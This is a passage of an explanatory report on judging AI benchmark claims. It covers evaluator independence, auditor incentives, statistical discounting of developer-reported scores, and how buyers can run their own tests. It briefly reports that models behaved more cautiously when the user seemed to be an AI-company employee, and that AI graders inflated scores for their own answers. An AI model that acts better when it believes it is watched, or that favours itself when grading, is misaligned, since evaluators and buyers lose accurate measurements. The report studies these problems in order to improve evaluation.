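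Standards bodies also work more slowly than developers. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified within about two years of creating it, and a committee could easily spend that long on a single document. A standard will last longer if it leaves the choice of tasks to documents that are easier to change and specifies what testers must record, such as the harness, the number of attempts and the rule for refusals.

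### Whether any standard has changed what developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the clearest sign that outside pressure can get companies to disclose more. Its average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after its researchers asked companies to submit reports and many disclosed information they hadn't published before. But the index is a grading scheme, not a standard, and its indicators changed in 2025, so the later scores don't show whether the improvement lasted.

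OpenAI's 2026 safety card for Astra includes details recommended in the STREAM standard that were missing from OpenAI's 2025 report, such as experts' scores on the virology test. But OpenAI may have added them for reasons unrelated to the standard, such as advice from SecureBio, which created the test.

There is no evidence yet on whether the newer rules work. GSA's clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026. Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, told IBM Research that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift", but this is a prediction. Researchers could test it with the project's own database. If developers' new results include the harness, the temperature and the number of attempts more often than their old ones did, and the increase is larger for developers that adopted the format, the standard is probably having an effect.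 Researchers would also have to search the original reports by hand, because better conversion software could fill in missing details in the database without any developer publishing more.

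## Whether outside testers are independent enough to rely on

A standard can specify what a tester records, but buyers also have to trust the tester. Someone who neither made nor sells a system may still earn fees from its developer, need the developer's permission to run the test, or have to show it the report before publication. Independence has at least five parts, and a developer can influence a result through any of them:

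| Question | What a developer could do |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | Stop paying a tester after a bad report |
| Who picks the tester? | Choose one known to be lenient |
| Who controls access? | Allow too little time, or refuse access to the next model |
| Who may publish? | Delay, edit or block the findings |
| Who keeps the test data? | Train on the questions |

A tester may have to give up one part of its independence to protect another. ARC Prize protected its private questions by declining to test Fable 5, but this left buyers without a verified score.

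### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial that tested the effect of how auditors are chosen and paid. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often didn't take all the required readings.

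The trial covered 473 plants over two years. A random half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

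| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, or false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports fell by about 80%. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The effect on their reports held when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, so better auditors joining the trial can't explain it.

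The 29-point gap is less certain than the improvement, because the researchers didn't choose the old-system plants for repeat visits entirely at random. The trial also can't show which of the changes worked, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment. With checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still win business by being lenient.

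Under the old system, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. These rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

### Whether the result applies to AI

A developer that hires its own evaluator is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory that hired its own auditor. But Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, while many AI testers publish theirs. Competitors and other testers can then challenge the results, and a tester that flatters one developer risks its reputation with everyone else. This should make AI testers more honest than the auditors in Gujarat.

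An AI tester can favour a developer without lying. Gujarat's auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their results was suspicious. But two honest AI testers can differ by several points because they chose different harnesses or token limits, so a developer could pick the tester whose usual methods suit its model.

Truthful reports may also have less effect in AI. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, so a bad report could be very expensive for a plant. No regulator penalises a developer like this for a poor coding score, so the developer will have a reason to improve only if buyers react. Assigning testers at random would also be difficult, because few organisations can test a leading AI model before its release, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year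 of the trial.

Repeat checks should be easier to copy. A single repeat can rarely expose a biased tester, because two scores near 80% on 500 tasks can differ by several points by chance. The standard error of their difference is 2.5 points. If a second tester repeats 20 such results under the same settings, the standard error of the average gap falls to 2.5/√20, or about 0.6 points. A tester who regularly adds 2 points would then stand out. The Gujarat researchers used a similar method when they averaged each auditor's errors over nine pollutants before setting the auditor's pay.

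### Credit ratings, cloud security and crash tests

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods alone wouldn't obviously explain that pattern, but companies that bring in more business may differ in other ways.

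In a similar arrangement for cloud computing, the US government relies on outside assessors to verify providers' security claims, and the providers pay those assessors, according to *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), an article for the news organisation ProPublica. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but not of how often the assessors got something wrong.

Car crash tests are a more encouraging example. Euro NCAP has published independent safety ratings since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it within months. Euro NCAP has since changed its tests several times, and it tells readers not to compare ratings from different periods.

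A crash laboratory can buy a car from a dealer and test it without the manufacturer's help. An AI tester can buy access to a model too, but only after release, and a closed model's developer receives every test question and can change the model the next day.

### How the main AI testers compare

No major tester is fully independent in all five parts:

| Tester | Signs of independence | Ties or limits |
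|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Runs released models itself | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owned 300 of its problems |
| METR | Took no payment for its review of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic controlled access and could edit the summary before METR approved it |
| Artificial Analysis | Runs the same tests on many developers' models | Needs developers' permission to test before release |
| Vals AI | Published a score for Fable 5 that counted refusals as failures | At least one legal vendor took its test and kept the result private |
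| CAISI | Chose its tests in advance and ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers | Has orders to work with leading American developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra | Needs developers for early access |

Testers are most independent when they test released products on their own initiative, because the developer doesn't choose them and can't easily stop them from publishing. Most public benchmark scores that a buyer would use to compare products come from this kind of testing. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are companies with customers, though, so a buyer relying heavily on their rankings should ask whether any ranked developers pay them.

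Developers have much more influence over tests done before release. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, and OpenAI could have given it less time. Even an unpaid outside tester may worry that publishing a harsh report will keep it out of the next round of testing.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions address financial ties, but Anthropic still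 picks the evaluators and controls their access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

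Those ties don't prove that METR has softened a finding. It has published results that developers probably didn't welcome, including the estimate that software maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed SWE-bench Verified. But that work concerned a public benchmark, and an evaluator has more reason to be cautious about something it learned inside a company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

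Working inside a company could create more such ties. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. An auditor who avoids the staff to stay independent may therefore miss problems.

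Another dispute is over what evaluators can publish. Anthropic reserves the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though Amodei says it couldn't remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects commercial and political motives to affect what companies remove. Evaluators could partly address this by stating how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

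Giving evaluators employee-like access could affect their measurements. The research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effect was small, but models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

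OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. METR now works with both companies, so it could help readers compare them, but the comparison will be fair only if METR gets similar access to both.

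### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Their leaders made this commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its most advanced models, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

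Companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, but auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies will have to hire the auditors a month before they need to have the standards those auditors would presumably check. The pledges are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

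The accord also leaves the auditors' terms almost entirely to the companies. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting the accord.

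Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors in Gujarat faced this problem, since one who took every reading at a textile plant would have lost money at the usual price.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, open methods and independent quality review. Minimum qualifications are unlikely to be enough, since Gujarat already required them. Independent review is more promising if the reviewers repeat some of the auditor's tests instead of just reading the report. Corporate accounting has a stronger model. Since 2002, a nonprofit body has decided who may audit American public companies, investigated auditors and imposed fines.

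Even a good audit under the accord would do little to help buyers choose a system. It would cover safety controls, such as those meant to stop a model from hacking other systems, and a company could pass even if its coding scores were badly inflated. A buyer who sees a favourable audit in a sales document should ask which controls the auditor examined, what it left out, and whether it had helped design any of them.

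### Letting third parties run launch benchmarks

A more ambitious proposal is for outsiders to run all the benchmarks in a launch report. The developer would give a testing organisation access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The organisation would use a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch. If the developer wanted to use its own harness, the report would include that score beside the standard one. The testers would be non-profits with several funders and no developers on their boards.

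Outside testing would help buyers mainly by making scores easier to compare. On GPQA Diamond, developers' scores averaged only about a point above Epoch AI's, so there was little inflation to remove. On agent tests, running every system with the same harness and token limit would matter far more.

A large developer could probably afford these tests. Artificial Analysis reported a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, ten benchmarks with 500 tasks each would cost about $133,000, or $265,000 with two harnesses. A small developer might struggle to pay this, which is a reason to fund the tests from a central pool to which larger companies contribute more.

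A week is a tight schedule, especially if a run fails or the developer is still changing the model. The tests would also expose the tester's private questions to the developer, as they do now. The developer, in turn, would have to trust the tester with an unreleased product, though access through a programming interface would at least keep the model's parameters private.

Skill may be harder to provide. A tester in a hurry could easily miss something like the Z.ai prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Running benchmarks takes fewer specialists than auditing a whole company, but testers would still need the developer's advice on settings. The testers could publish that advice so readers can judge whether it gave the model an unfair advantage.

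Under the proposal, developers would still choose the tests, so an independent organisation could measure every score correctly and still help a developer hide its worst results. A fixed set of core tests for all developers would prevent this, provided the tester published every result from them. Developers might refuse to take part, but large buyers could require it in their contracts.

Someone should also check the testers. After a model's release, a second organisation could buy ordinary customer access and repeat two of the ten benchmarks, picked at random, for about $27,000. That would show whether the first tester's scores can be reproduced and whether the developer is selling the same model it submitted for testing. The o3 model that OpenAI released, for example, was not the version that got the FrontierMath score OpenAI had announced.

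## How to discount a developer's claim and choose between systems

Because outsiders don't run every launch benchmark, a buyer will usually have a developer-reported score for one product, a third-party score for another and perhaps nothing for a third. The buyer can first sort the claims by whether they can be compared, then adjust the ones that need it, and then check whether a different adjustment would change the choice. If it would, the buyer needs its own test or a contract that makes the seller bear the risk.

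### Sorting the claims

Two scores are comparable if they come from the same tasks, the same metric and similar test conditions. They are adjustable if the buyer knows what differs and can calculate or estimate its effect. Otherwise, the buyer shouldn't compare them.

| Two claims | Group | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Two models' scores from one outside tester's standard run | Comparable | Check whether the gap exceeds chance |
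| One score counts refusals as failures, the other doesn't | Adjustable | Recalculate from the counts |
| One score covers 477 tasks, the other all 500 | Adjustable | Work out the limits of the difference |
| A developer's score and an outsider's, with similar harnesses | Adjustable | Estimate the reporting bias |
| Two agent scores, one from an unknown harness | Not comparable | Ask for the harness, or rerun the test |
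| "90% accuracy in internal testing" and anything else | Not comparable | Ask for the tasks and the metric |

A developer's table of its rivals' scores can belong to any of these groups. Türkoğlu cites the Mistral 7B report as a good example, because Mistral reran every rival model with its own evaluation software. Mistral may still have taken more care over its own model, but readers know where each number came from.

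For coding scores, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds two useful questions: how old the tasks are compared with the model's training data, and how many of the model's passes still counted as passes after somebody strengthened the tests or checked the code by hand. If nobody has strengthened the tests or checked the code, the buyer should allow for a larger error in the score.

### Adjusting a score

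Medical researchers have a method for combining studies of uneven quality. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied it in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009) to eight studies of an injection for pregnant women, only one of which was a randomised trial. They kept the weaker studies and estimated how biased each one was and how uncertain they were about that bias. The adjustment moved the combined result by only about 10% but almost tripled the variance.

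The same reasoning works for a developer's score:

$$\text{reported score} = \text{true score} + \text{reporting bias} + \text{noise}$$

The true score is what a neutral tester would find with unlimited tasks. Across claims like this one, the bias has a mean of $m$ and a variance of $t^2$. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2$. A buyer often has only one score per product, so it helps to add a prior, which is what the buyer would have expected before seeing the score. If the prior has mean $p$ and variance $v$, the best estimate of the true score behind a reported score $y$ is

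$$\frac{\dfrac{y-m}{t^2+s^2}+\dfrac{p}{v}}{\dfrac{1}{t^2+s^2}+\dfrac{1}{v}}$$

The discount therefore has two parts. Subtracting $m$ lowers the score, and a larger $t$ gives the score less weight against the prior.

Suppose similar products score about 74 on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5. System A's developer reports 82. The buyer thinks such claims are 3 points too high on average, give or take 4, and that chance adds an error of 2 points. System B has a third-party score of 78, which the buyer assumes is unbiased on average.

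| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 82 | 78 |
| Mean bias $m$ | 3 | 0 |
| Spread of bias $t$ | 4 | 1 |
| Noise $s$ | 2 | 2 |
| Score after subtracting $m$ | 79 | 78 |
| Weight of the score, $1/(t^2+s^2)$ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Weight of the prior, $1/v$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Estimate | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A was 4 points ahead and is now half a point behind. Subtracting the bias removed 3 points of its lead. A lost the other 1.5 points because its score is less certain, so the prior pulls it down further.

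But this is hardly a reason to buy B. The difference between the estimates is 0.56 points, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.3^2+2.0^2}$, or 3.9. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that B is better is only about 0.56. The published scores can't settle which system is better, so a test is worth considering.

### Where the size of the bias could come from

Nobody has measured $m$ and $t$ well for AI. For a familiar question test, the best source is the comparison of eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores with Epoch AI's own. The gaps averaged about one point, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, some of which is chance. A buyer might therefore use 1 for both $m$ and $t$ on such a test. In the example, A's estimate would then be 79.8, and the probability that A is the better system would be about 0.8.

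Other evidence points to larger biases. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an outside run from 2023 in which a Gemini model scored 65.2% on MMLU, compared with 71.8% in Google's paper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that third-party evaluations often give substantially lower scores than developers report. Such cases attract attention because the gaps are large, so their average would overstate the bias in an ordinary claim. On coding tests, the gaps between CAISI's scores and published ones average about 3 points for two models, but two models are far too few to establish a typical gap, and CAISI's scores tend to be low.

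The spread is even harder to estimate than the mean. In the Evaluation Cards database, Reuel and colleagues found that the two scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 51.9% of the cases they could compare. If those differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is nearly 8 points, or about 5.5 for each score. That figure includes chance, mismatched settings and wrongly matched names as well as bias, so it is better used as an upper limit for $t$ than as an estimate.

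A buyer can calculate some parts of the bias, such as the gain from publishing the best of several runs, if the developer discloses enough about its testing. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar upward bias when testers tuned a set-up and then reported the best version's score on the data used for tuning.

Other parts belong in $t$, because nobody knows their direction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computers running a test can change coding scores by several percentage points. Adding tasks doesn't average this effect out if every task runs on the same machines.

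For everything else, Turner and colleagues asked four assessors to mark a range for each bias, so that the truth seemed twice as likely to lie inside the range as outside. Half the range's width serves as the standard deviation. In the example, $m = 3$ and $t = 4$ would mean a range from −1 to 7 points. They recommend using four or five assessors. The assessment took about two hours per study, after someone had spent at least three hours on a checklist. A purchasing team could do this for two finalists, but hardly for twenty bidders.

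These ranges are still opinions. Turner and colleagues used opinions partly because published studies of bias in medicine reported only averages, not how much bias varies from study to study. There are far fewer such studies for AI.

### How much bias would change the choice

Because $m$ is so uncertain, a buyer is often better off asking how large the bias would have to be to reverse the choice. Medical researchers call this threshold analysis, and a buyer can do a rough version without any model. A leads B by 4 points, so B is better only if A's score is overstated by at least 4 points more than B's.

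The full model allows a more careful version, in which the buyer changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| A's mean bias is 6, not 3 | 75.1 | 77.3 |
| A's mean bias is 2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| A's mean bias is 1 | 77.9 | 77.3 |
| The spread of A's bias is 2, not 4 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| The prior mean is 80, not 74 | 79.4 | 78.3 |

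The choice switches from B to A if A's mean bias is below 2 points, which is well within the assessors' range of −1 to 7, or if the buyer expected products like these to score above 76. A buyer who can't justify expecting a score of 74 rather than 77 shouldn't choose B on this evidence.

Many choices are less sensitive to the assumed bias. If A's developer had reported 90, the mean bias would have to reach 10 points before B came out ahead. A bias that large is implausible on a multiple-choice test but could easily occur on an agent test with different harnesses, which is why such agent scores belong among the claims that are not comparable.

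Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, applied the check to 25 trials of weight-loss programmes. The trials favoured low-fat diets. For each of the ten comparisons between types of diet, the researchers asked how large an error would change the recommendation. In six, even an error of 5 kg would not have changed it. In three, an error of a kilogram or less would have changed it to low-carbohydrate diets. Those three would be the ones to study in another trial. A buyer can likewise start by checking the vendor's scores for which a small error would change the choice.

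### What to assume about a missing score

In Dye's model of disclosure, what a buyer should assume about a missing score depends on how many developers would have run the test. Leaving the score blank and averaging the rest rewards a developer for hiding its worst result. Assuming the worst would also be a mistake, because in practice some sellers stay silent even when their results aren't the worst.

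Suppose again that products average 74 with a standard deviation of 5, now with a normal distribution. If sellers hide results when it pays to, and buyers allow for this, the expected score of a silent seller is:

| Developers who have a result | Expected score if none is published |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73.8 |
| 50% | 72.6 |
| 90% | 69.5 |
| 99% | 65.4 |

The buyer could use the figure in the second column as its estimate until the vendor supplies a score. The penalty for a missing score is negligible for a new or expensive test, but almost 9 points for one that nearly every developer runs. These figures assume that developers withhold results strategically, so the penalty is too large for a developer that simply had no time to run the test. The buyer should ask why the score is missing before applying it.

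Another option is to predict the missing score from the scores that exist. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the possible combinations. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the pattern in the scores. When they hid known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual score. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions ranked the two correctly 92.1% of the time.

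An error of 4.6 points is small enough to decide which products deserve a closer look, but too large to choose between close competitors. The method learns only from published scores, so if developers withhold their bad results, its predictions for the missing ones will be too high. When sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the figure from the developer's release announcement if there was one, so many of their predictions estimate what a developer would report. A buyer should subtract the reporting bias from those predictions too.

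A prediction can still help a buyer negotiate. If a vendor's other scores suggest that its system would get about 80% on a standard test, but the vendor won't share the result, the buyer can ask what went wrong.

### Comparing systems tested on different benchmarks

Sometimes two products have no benchmark in common. Statisticians can still link their scores if enough other models have taken both tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability:

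$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. This method needs only the total scores that developers publish, whereas CAISI's similar method uses results from individual tasks.

Suppose one system scores 80% on a benchmark with difficulty 1.5 and slope 3, and another scores 55% on a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 2. Solving the equation for capability gives

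$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

which is 1.96 for the first system and 2.10 for the second. The system with the lower score is therefore the more capable, because its test was harder. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the gap of 0.14 is worth about three months of progress at that rate.

Linking doesn't remove reporting bias, and it magnifies the bias near the top of a benchmark. On the first benchmark, exaggerating a score by 3 points raises a system's estimated capability by 0.06 if its true score is 77%, but by 0.24 if its true score is 94%. The second error is larger than the gap between the two systems. Many of the scores Ho and colleagues used also came from outside sources with different harnesses.

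A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied models on 12 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs, four of which imitate paid work. Those four didn't measure a separate ability. But with the statistical methods that fitted best, three numbers per model predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did. A general index therefore shows fairly well which systems are strong, but less well which is best at one company's work.

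Developers can influence an index through which benchmarks they report. If the index weights every benchmark equally, four similar mathematics tests count four times. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) tried to correct this by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. It used 5,371 developer-reported scores, which covered only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark combinations. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. This advantage could reverse when models had scores on different benchmarks, so the paper proposed setting the weights separately for each model. Using all the benchmarks predicted held-out rankings slightly better than using ten standard ones, so the less famous results are still useful to a buyer.

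### Numerical discounts or simple grades

Many organisations prefer to label evidence rather than calculate with it. The best-known scheme in medicine is GRADE, which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and loses up to two levels for each of five kinds of problem. *CINeMA* notes that the World Health Organization and many other bodies have adopted GRADE. For AI, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving each stage of a system's life one of four ratings, and giving the whole system the rating of its weakest stage.

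Grades are quick to give, easy to explain to a committee, and don't require anyone to invent a figure for $t$. A purchasing team could give its top grade to its own test results, the next to third-party scores with full settings, a lower one to developers' scores with full settings, and the lowest to any scores without full settings.

But a buyer can't tell from a grade which way a score is wrong, or by how much. Turner and colleagues reject weighting studies by quality scores partly for this reason, and partly because many items on quality checklists may have nothing to do with bias. Caldwell and colleagues found no relation between GRADE ratings and whether plausible bias would change a recommendation. In the weight-loss trials, one comparison rated "low" would have needed an error of 4.5 kg to change the recommendation. Rating a whole system by its weakest stage has a similar drawback,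 because a missing document can give a product a low rating even when the document has no bearing on the choice.

The case against numerical discounts is that they look more exact than they are. Estimates of 76.8 and 77.3 depend on values of $m$ and $t$ that four people may have guessed in an afternoon. A manager who already prefers B can also make it score higher by choosing a larger $m$. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that its questions about a public score "do not yield a universal correction formula."

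Buyers can get most of the benefit of both by using grades to discard weak claims and then comparing the rest with the reversal check, which doesn't require a single agreed value of $m$. Britain's health guidance body, NICE, recommends something similar for complicated comparisons of treatments, according to *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain*, a review that used threshold analysis instead of GRADE for that reason. The full model is worth the effort mainly when a buyer must decide how much to spend on testing. Buyers who use it should fix $m$ and $t$ before opening the bids and apply the same values to every developer that offers the same kind of evidence.

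### Building a test from real work

The best tasks for a buyer's own test are ones its staff have recently finished. The buyer should draw them at random from several months of work, because people asked to suggest examples tend to remember the unusual ones. For each task, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the original instruction, the files as they were before the work began, and the evidence that led someone to accept the result. Vendors shouldn't see the tasks before the test. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the contract should bar the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them.

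Both systems should do every task. Each should be the version the buyer would pay for, run with the same hosting company, effort level and tools as in daily use. If the vendors recommend different settings, each system can use its own vendor's, as long as those settings will also be available after the sale.

Graders should decide whether they would accept the work, not just whether it passes an automatic check. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed such checks, which is a good reason to give staff time to this. Graders should see the answers in random order and not know which system produced each one.

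An AI grader is cheaper than a human one but may favour its own answers. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that work with images and text graded one another's conversations. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each answer was, models gained an average of 2.6 points from grading themselves, and the weakest model gained 12.9. *Play Favorites* (2025) used human ratings as the standard and found that GPT-4 also favoured other models from the same family.

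An AI judge can favor its own answers even when the names are hidden, because the writing style remains. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from real scientific requests, used blind AI judges, and GPT-5.6 Sol still inflated its own score by about twice the gap between the first- and second-placed models. Another judge, Grok 4.5, showed almost no bias. A buyer comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's products should therefore use a grader from neither company and have staff regrade a sample of the answers.

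The result to compare is the cost of a completed task, not the success rate. Let $a$ be the price of an attempt, $g$ the cost of checking it, $p$ the success rate and $h$ the cost of having staff do a failed task by hand. Each task then costs

$$a + g + (1-p)h$$

Suppose one system costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 77% of the time, while another costs $2.00 and succeeds 82% of the time. Checking costs $5 either way. If a failed task costs $40 to do by hand, the first system costs $14.70 per task and the second $14.20, so the second is cheaper overall. If a failed task costs only $20, the first is cheaper, at $10.10 compared with $10.60. The formula assumes that checking catches every failure, so the buyer should add the cost of any mistakes that get through.

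### How many tasks the test needs

When two systems do the same tasks, only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails reveal a difference between them. Suppose this happens on 20% of tasks, and the buyer wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points. By the formula for comparing an old model with its replacement, the difference has a variance of $0.20 - 0.05^2$, or about 0.20, per task. Miller's sample-size formula then gives

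$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.20}{0.05^2} \approx 627$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real gap of 5 points. A buyer needs about 625 tasks. If the systems differed in outcome on only 10% of tasks, half as many would be enough.

| Tasks | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points |
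| 200 | 9 points |
| 400 | 6 points |
| 625 | 5 points |
| 2,500 | 2.5 points |

A hundred tasks can therefore show that a product is much worse than its rival, but will usually miss a difference of a few points. A buyer that can't find more tasks can repeat the ones it has. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less, because they can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions. The free software library *evalci* takes task-by-task results from common harnesses and calculates the confidence interval for the difference.

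A buyer has to choose a system either way, so it doesn't always need a statistically significant difference. In the earlier example, B was half a point ahead, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Suppose A then leads by 3 points on a test of 200 tasks, with a standard error of 3.2 points. If the benchmark and the buyer's tasks measure the same ability, weighting the two results by their precision puts A ahead by 1.6 points, with a 0.74 probability that it is better. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the buyer should now choose A unless B is cheaper.

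The same model shows how much testing is worth paying for. If the buyer simply took B, it would lose 1.3 points on average compared with someone who knew for certain which system was better. Tests of different sizes would recover part of that loss:

| Tasks | Average gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 points |
| 200 | 1.0 points |
| 625 | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points |

Suppose the company has 50,000 tasks a year and each failure costs $10 to fix, so one percentage point is worth $5,000 a year. A test of 200 tasks would then be worth nearly $5,000 for each year the company keeps the system. Expanding the test to 625 tasks would add only about $1,000, so the smaller test makes sense for a purchase of this size. A company with a hundred times as many tasks should test on at least 625, and probably more.

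If the benchmark is a poor predictor of performance on the buyer's own work, the buyer should assume a larger spread $t$ for both systems, which makes testing more valuable. A comparison of this size doesn't help with rare but very serious failures, since even 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

### Making the seller carry the risk

Any test a buyer can afford will leave some uncertainty. A contract can shift part of the resulting risk to the seller, who knows the product better. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a guide for public buyers from the research group TAIRC, argues that listing risks does nothing to control them unless the list changes the contract.

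The simplest contract term is a trial period, which should last long enough to produce the number of tasks the buyer needs. If staff handle 30 suitable tasks a day, 625 tasks take 21 working days, so a free week is too short. The buyer should be able to leave at the end of the trial without paying for the rest of the contract.

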